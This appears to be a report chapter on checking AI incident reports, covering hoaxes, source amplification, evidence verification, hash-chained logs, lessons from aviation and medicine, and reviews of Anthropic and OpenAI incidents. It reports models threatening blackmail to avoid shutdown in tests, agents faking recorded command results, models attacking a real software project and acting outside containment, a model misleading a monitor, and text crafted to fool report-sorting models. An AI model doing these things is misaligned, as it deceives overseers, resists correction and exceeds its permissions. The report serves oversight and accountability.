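### Hoaxes about AI behaviour

People wrote some of the posts that readers attributed to AI agents on Moltbook, the platform for agents mentioned earlier. The platform became famous in early 2026 for posts in which agents seemed to discuss their lives and plans. In February, according to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, called it effectively the beginning of the "singularity", the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. Moltbook's database was also exposed, so anyone who copied the login tokens could have posted in an agent's name.

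This was the opposite of the mistake in the RubyGems flood, where investigators took agents for a human attacker. Three months after Musk's remark, OpenAI's agents really did begin leaving notes for one another on a public wiki, and a reader who had learned from Moltbook that such posts are pranks would have wrongly dismissed them.

Some exaggerated stories start from a real experiment. Anthropic reported that in tests its models had tried to contact the police when asked to do something that might be illegal, and had threatened to blackmail a user who planned to switch them off. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* stressed that this seemed to have happened only in research. A retelling that leaves out the test presents a finding about what a model can do as something it did in real use. In the later Philadelphia case, a model really did contact the police, but it was filling in a form as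 an exercise and had no crime to report. Anyone who took this for whistleblowing would have looked for the wrong cause.

Even accurate coverage can be slightly misleading. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* called the tip the first known instance of a "rogue AI" apparently sending false information to the authorities. "Rogue" suggests that the model defied its instructions, but those instructions did not mention forms.

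### How one source comes to look like several

A claim can gain authority without anyone making anything up. The post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model. It was a comment by people who compile news stories, but the Guardian's headline called it a "study", so readers could reasonably assume that researchers had collected new data. The claim could then return to incident databases, which draw mainly on news stories.

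Language models add another layer of copying. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for example, has a summary marked as AI-generated. The monitor's two entries for the German wiki had wrong dates. A chatbot or journalist relying on them would repeat the errors under the OECD's name, although the OECD warns users not to present the monitor's contents as its official view.

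Many outlets reported the Philadelphia tip, but almost all of their information came from two documents, the police statement and Anthropic's report. The police could confirm from their own records that they had treated the message as spam, and they knew when Anthropic contacted them. They learned from Anthropic when the tip was submitted and when the company discovered it. If Anthropic had found the tip a month before 28 September, the date it gave, more of the delay would be a failure to report and less a failure to notice, and news stories repeating the date would not reveal this. Nothing suggests that the date is wrong, but Anthropic is its only source. Similarly, the 1.4 per cent figure for exploited flaws comes only from VulnCheck, however many articles quote it.

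### Who gains from hiding or inventing a problem

AI developers can avoid lawsuits and delays by concealing a problem, but they can also attract customers and investors with alarming accounts of a model's power. The clearest documented case of suppression is OpenAI's use, until 2024, of exit agreements that discouraged departing staff from criticising it. Terms like these discourage people from giving warnings, and nobody can count how many warnings were withheld.

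It is often harder to tell concealment from ordinary caution. In a letter of 2 September 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs of the intrusions it disclosed in July and had not fully answered most of the congressman's questions. He had asked how often models used inside the company had acted outside the closed environment meant to contain them, and Congress did not get that figure. Logs can expose victims' systems, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed further cases in October, so the refusal is weak evidence that the company was trying to hide something.

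Garrity, a critic who considers Glasswing's results underwhelming, also has a commercial interest, because his employer, VulnCheck, sells a service for identifying which flaws deserve attention. His counts are still useful because he based them on Anthropic's own ledger, which others can read.

The table covers both directions. For the dangers in its last column, there appears to be no confirmed public case involving AI incident reports.

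| Who | Possible gain | What is documented | What is only feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Fewer lawsuits and delays, or a reputation for powerful models | Exit agreements that penalised criticism | Destroying logs or faking safety results |
| Rivals | A competitor's embarrassment | Open accusations, such as Anthropic's that Chinese companies copied Claude | Staging an incident with a competitor's model |
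| Campaigners | Attention, donations, stricter laws | Lawsuits and publicity over real incidents | Inventing or doctoring cases |
| States | Influence or secrecy | The Pravda network's planted falsehoods; the US instruction to its testing body to stop publishing evaluations | Flooding another country's reporting office |
| Criminals and fraudsters | Time to work unnoticed, or reward money | Spies posing as security testers; made-up flaws submitted for bounties | Decoy reports sent to cover an attack |

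Much of the documented conduct involves only real events. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the suit has no merit but admits that the break-in happened. Selecting true facts takes less effort than inventing false ones and is much safer for whoever does it. A campaigner can publicise the ten worst of a million conversations, and a company can choose which dates an outside investigator examines, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood.

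States are the best equipped to invent incidents as well as report real ones selectively. The operators of the Pravda network, for example, could supply an incident database with news articles about an AI failure that never happened. A database that counts published articles as evidence would have little protection if the articles agreed with one another.

### Deceiving the software that sorts reports

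There are too many reports for people to read, so language models increasingly sort them first. They classify articles for the OECD, security logs at Hugging Face and transcripts at Anthropic. Whoever writes a report can therefore try to influence the model, perhaps by including text addressed to it instead of to human readers, or by describing a serious event so that it looks routine. An opponent who can test many versions against a similar model could keep the one that works.

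There is evidence that such software can fail this way, though none yet from an attack on a public reporting channel. Mythos 5 misled one of Anthropic's monitors, apparently unintentionally, by talking about a simulation. An outsider trying to mislead a monitor would have the advantage of choosing words for that purpose.

An attack that gets a true report rejected is also harder to detect than one that gets a false report through. A person reads the false report and may notice that it is false, but nobody looks at the rejected report again, as happened with the Philadelphia tip.

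### Dismissing true evidence as fake

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that convincing fakes bring to people who want to deny something real. Someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and the claim becomes more plausible as the public sees more deepfakes.

When AI tools make screenshots easier to fake, real screenshots become weaker evidence. Suppose a complaint about a chatbot starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true, and 90 per cent of people with a true complaint can produce a screenshot. If only 1 per cent of people with a false complaint could produce a convincing one, a screenshot would raise the probability that the complaint is true to 91 per cent. If AI tools let 45 per cent of them do so, the same screenshot would raise it only to 18 per cent. The company could then reasonably tell an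 honest complainant that the screenshot proves little.

Real evidence about AI agents is particularly easy to dismiss as fake. Now that OpenAI's agents are easy to imitate, a developer could dismiss a real trace of its own agents as a copycat's joke. Often only the developer's logs could show whether the trace is real, and the developer decides whether anyone else sees them.

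## Checking reports and deciding when to act

Suppose the manager of a medical clinic emails an AI developer to say that the developer's agents have been cancelling patients' appointments. She attaches a screenshot. The developer has to find out whether she is right, and may have to act before it knows. Regulators and journalists who receive such a report face the same problem with less access to the evidence.

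### From an email to an established fact

The easiest check is to ask the manager how she knows. If a receptionist told her about the cancellations, the developer needs to talk to the receptionist. The developer should also consider what the manager might gain. A clinic that wants a refund may exaggerate, but people with a motive often tell the truth, so a motive is a reason to check the report more carefully rather than dismiss it. Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more trust. For example, Anthropic had little to gain from inventing an eleven-month gap in its biological filters.

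Next, the developer needs the original evidence. The screenshot is only a picture of the booking system, so the developer asks for the system's log file, which should show the time and internet address behind each cancellation. It also asks who has handled the file. It has to ask quickly, because many systems delete their logs after a few weeks.

A second clinic with the same complaint would corroborate the first if it had noticed the problem on its own. But if both clinics bought their booking software from the same supplier, a fault in that software could explain both complaints.

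Reproduction means giving the same model the same task and seeing whether it misbehaves again. A language model's output is partly random, so one attempt proves little. If an agent cancels appointments in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 runs will show no cancellations.

Replaying the incident helped explain why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test in July 2026. Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the transcript, and it began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The other models mostly held back in the same situation, so the faulty test does not fully explain the attack. However, every replay started partway through the transcript, so the 83 per cent does not measure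 how often Mythos 5 would get that far from a fresh start.

Attribution is a separate step, because a model that can cancel appointments didn't necessarily cancel these. Another company's agents may run on the same cloud service, or a thief may be using a customer's access key. The best evidence is a match between the developer's records and those of the affected organization, like the one that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in. In the clinic's case, the developer would look for transcripts of its agents cancelling those appointments at those times.

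### Tamper-evident logs, share links and identifiers

Matching records are weaker evidence if somebody could have edited them. A hash chain makes later edits visible. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code. Each code in the chain depends on a log entry and the previous code, so changing one entry changes its code and the codes that follow.

In a toy version simple enough to work out by hand, each entry is the number of outside connections that a supposedly sealed test machine made in one hour. The code starts at 1, and the rule for each new entry is to multiply the previous code by 31, add the entry, divide by 997 and keep the remainder.

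| Hour | True entry | Code | Entry after tampering | Code after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| 2 | 45 | 9 | 0 | 961 |
| 3 | 7 | 286 | 7 | 885 |
| 4 | 0 | 890 | 0 | 516 |

At the end of the fourth hour, the company gives the code 890 to an outside auditor. If someone later changes the 45 to 0, the log produces 516 instead, and the auditor knows the log has changed. With only 997 possible codes, a forger could easily find a different false log that ends in 890. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes and is designed to make that search infeasible.

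The auditor is essential because whoever controls the log can change an entry and recalculate every code after it. A hash chain can expose later edits, but it cannot establish that an entry was true when it was recorded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that in over 7 per cent of the transcripts from the OpenAI case, agents had faked the recorded result of at least one command. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious experiments, and it found no case in which agents had managed to edit a transcript afterwards.

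Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat an agent's transcript as untrusted input and protect the systems that record it as security-critical. He notes that current agents are fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. If that changes, investigators who rely on transcripts will have a harder job.

Members of the public can support a report with a share link, which is harder to fake than a screenshot because it opens a copy of the conversation on the developer's server. But the link may leave out standing instructions the user gave the model beforehand, and the user or the developer can delete it. Whoever checks the report should save a copy in an independent web archive and ask the user for a full export of the conversation. Agents that work on a user's computer may produce no link, only session files that the user can edit.

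A website could attribute visits more easily if agents carried identifiers that were harder to fake than account names, such as digital signatures. The developer would sign each request with a secret key, and the website would check the signature against a public key. A valid signature is strong evidence of whose agent sent the request, unless somebody has stolen the key. The website can infer very little from a missing signature. Identifiers would therefore work best for ordinary visits and be less useful for the incidents that most need attribution. An agent that has left its test environment may use a route that adds no signature, and a criminal running a downloaded model has no reason to sign anything.

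### Aviation: candour in exchange for limited immunity

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no channel carried the warning to other airlines.

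The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing anything and alerts the authorities to urgent hazards. The system has collected more than two million reports.

In return, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The offer does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers whether a regulator or a non-regulatory agency should run an AI reporting scheme. Aviation's experience suggests that a non-regulatory agency is the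 better choice for near misses, which may never be discovered unless the people involved report them.

The bargain works because the FAA controls the penalty a pilot fears most. A regulator's promise not to prosecute wouldn't protect an AI engineer from their employer, or the employer from lawsuits, which are the greater threats to each. Pilots also want hazards fixed because they could die in a crash. An airliner type may fly for decades, so a lesson about it remains useful, whereas developers replace AI models within months.

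### Medicine: useful patterns in very incomplete data

Most suspected side effects of medicines go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. Regulators cope by looking for disproportionate pairs, meaning a drug and a reaction that appear together in reports more often than expected. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

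PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, b is the number of other reports about the drug, and c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs.

The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose an office has 400 reports about one product, 24 of them about delusions, and 3,600 reports about all other products, 72 of them about delusions. Delusions make up 6 per cent of reports for the first product and 2 per cent for the rest, so the ratio is 3. If the first product's users became half as likely to report problems of any kind, the office would have about 12 reports of delusions out of 200 for that product, and the ratio would still be 3.

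Evans, Waller and Davis described the ratio in 2001. They treated a pair as a signal if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. (Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and here it is about 25.) Their method produced 481 signals for 15 newly marketed drugs. On closer examination, 70 per cent were known side effects, 13 per cent probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17 per cent needed further investigation. Officials can therefore use the ratio to decide what to investigate, but not to establish a cause.

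Publicity can make the method unreliable in both fields. A newspaper story linking one chatbot to delusions would prompt more reports of that pair, and the ratio would rise even if harm had not. A fault common to all chatbots would be even harder to detect, because each product would have a ratio of about 1. This is less of a problem in medicine because drugs differ more from one another, whereas developers train leading models in similar ways on similar text. Unlike a pill, which keeps its formula, a chatbot can also change overnight under the same name, so a useful report needs the date and, if possible, the model version.

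### Outbreaks: rumours that oblige somebody to answer

The World Health Organization (WHO) treats rumours as leads. It verified 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001, and it first learned of 56 per cent of them through a Canadian system that scans news reports. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO can ask a government to verify an unofficial report, and the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger justifies it, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

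This is the most useful of the three models for AI because it requires someone to respond to a report that hasn't yet been proven. If the maintainers of RubyGems had asked the main AI developers about the flood of packages in May 2026, no rule would have required a reply. No international body has WHO's role for AI, and creating one would not solve the problem of getting evidence. Two laboratories can test samples from the same patient, but an AI developer often holds the only complete record of what its agents did. The body would need the power to see those records as well as ask about them.

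### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used eight claims to assess the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how much safeguards would limit the damage.

In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than that alignment training or safeguards would prevent it. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so we cannot assume the same verdict for the next model.

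They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If an assessment would probably conclude "low" whether the risk was low or high, that conclusion is little evidence of safety because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight. METR read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, though it did neither. Based on examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but it did not specify in the review how much weaker.

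METR has sometimes disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning even when it accepted the rating. In March, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is not available for a model that Anthropic keeps internal. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research and development was very low.

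METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on the much deeper access described earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from mid-July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has been crossed. A threshold gives poor warning if experts with months of access can say only that a model may have passed it, and outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions.

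*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic and depends on access that the company can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Its published disagreements are evidence that it does not simply approve what it reads, but it cannot force a company to disclose anything if the company can withdraw its access. A legal right of access would solve that problem, though not the shortage of staff.

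Preparing material for an outside reviewer can reveal problems before the reviewer reads any of it. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth intrusion while assembling transcripts for METR.

### What METR and Redwood could examine at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought and a copy of the main message board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They had originally planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back after they identified gaps in the data in their draft reports. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, up from the roughly 285 they had worked with before.

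The investigators tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to check whether a company has handed over a misleading selection, although OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the board.

They could not try to reproduce the behaviour of the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The period therefore included the alert of 27 June, but the questions did not cover the decision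 to let the test continue.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no instance of it lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been more independent.

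METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report and limited it to 30 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. METR also admits that some of its editing decisions considered whether the report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader thought the method would fail catastrophically against a more dangerous AI, while another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more information.

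OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With that access, the investigators might have reproduced the behaviour and found out how it arose.

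### Waiting for proof, or acting on weak evidence

The swine flu scare of 1976 is a strong argument for waiting. A new strain infected soldiers at a US army base and killed one. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. No pandemic followed, but the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials halted the programme in December.

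People who act too early on AI reports could also do harm by accusing the wrong company, cutting off a service that hospitals use, or teaching the public to ignore the next warning. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that AI agents bring real risks but asks people who predict catastrophe to explain how it would happen. This is reasonable, because officials can't choose a response to an alarming story with no clear pathway to harm. The article also expects the necessary measures to be less sweeping than the alarm suggests.

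Thalidomide shows how waiting for more evidence can cause harm. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the manufacturer that the drug might be causing birth defects. He had a series of cases but no explanation of how the drug could cause them. The company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks, after a newspaper reported his suspicion. In Canada it remained legally on sale until March 1962, so more pregnant women could take it while the evidence accumulated.

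Conclusive proof of an AI problem may come only after it has caused harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should draw on modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of that attack described it as a major warning shot, and possibly the last. If that is right, waiting for a worse incident before acting could mean acting too late.

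The two historical cases differ mainly in how easily officials could reverse the decision, since a company can put a sleeping pill back on sale but nobody can undo 40 million injections. In 1976 the virologist Albert Sabin came to favour stockpiling the vaccine until the virus had spread, which would have kept most of the benefit of acting early while avoiding most of the harm. Much of the dispute over AI warnings disappears if the first response has few drawbacks and can be reversed. The hard cases are those in which even a temporary measure has serious drawbacks, or the harm would arrive before anyone could check the warning.

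### Matching the response to the evidence

Each response has its own threshold under the earlier rule on the costs of mistakes. The table gives invented figures for the clinic's complaint. Each cost is relative to the extra harm that response would prevent if the complaint were true, beyond what the responses above it would prevent.

| Response | What the developer does | Cost if the complaint is false | Probability needed |
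|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Questions the clinic and its own engineers | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Preserve evidence | Stops the deletion of relevant logs | 0.01 | 1% |
| Restrict | Blocks its agents from booking websites | 0.33 | 25% |
| Pause | Stops all the agents in that test | 4 | 80% |

The threshold for pausing is high because blocking the booking websites would already prevent most of the harm. If the agents could easily switch to other targets, the block would prevent less harm, leaving more for a pause to prevent, so the threshold for pausing would fall.

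Suppose that one in 50 such complaints is true. On Monday the probability is 2 per cent, which is enough for the developer to ask questions and preserve the logs. On Tuesday the clinic sends its server records, which show cancellations from a cloud service at the stated times. Such records are 12 times as likely if the complaint is true as if it is false, so the probability rises to 20 per cent. On Wednesday a second clinic, which uses different booking software and doesn't know about the first, reports the same thing. That report is eight times as likely if the complaint is true, so the probability rises to 66 per cent and the developer blocks its agents from booking websites. On Thursday the developer's engineers find transcripts that match the cancellations. These are 50 times as likely if the complaint is true, so the probability rises to 99 per cent and the developer pauses the test.

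Waiting for the transcripts would have let the agents cancel appointments for another day, but a developer that paused them on Monday would have been wrong 49 times out of 50. The probability on Wednesday depends heavily on whether the second clinic's report is independent of the first. If both clinics used the same booking software, the second report might be only 1.2 times as likely if the complaint were true as if it were false. The probability would then be about 23 per cent, and the developer would leave its agents running until the engineers had finished their search.

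Nobody can estimate such numbers precisely during an incident, so it is better to agree in advance which kinds of evidence trigger which response. Each restriction also needs an expiry date, after which somebody must either give reasons for renewing it or lift it. Otherwise, a false alarm could leave a service blocked for months because nobody wants to take responsibility for restoring it.

The agreement also needs a time limit for the decision. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, an agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.
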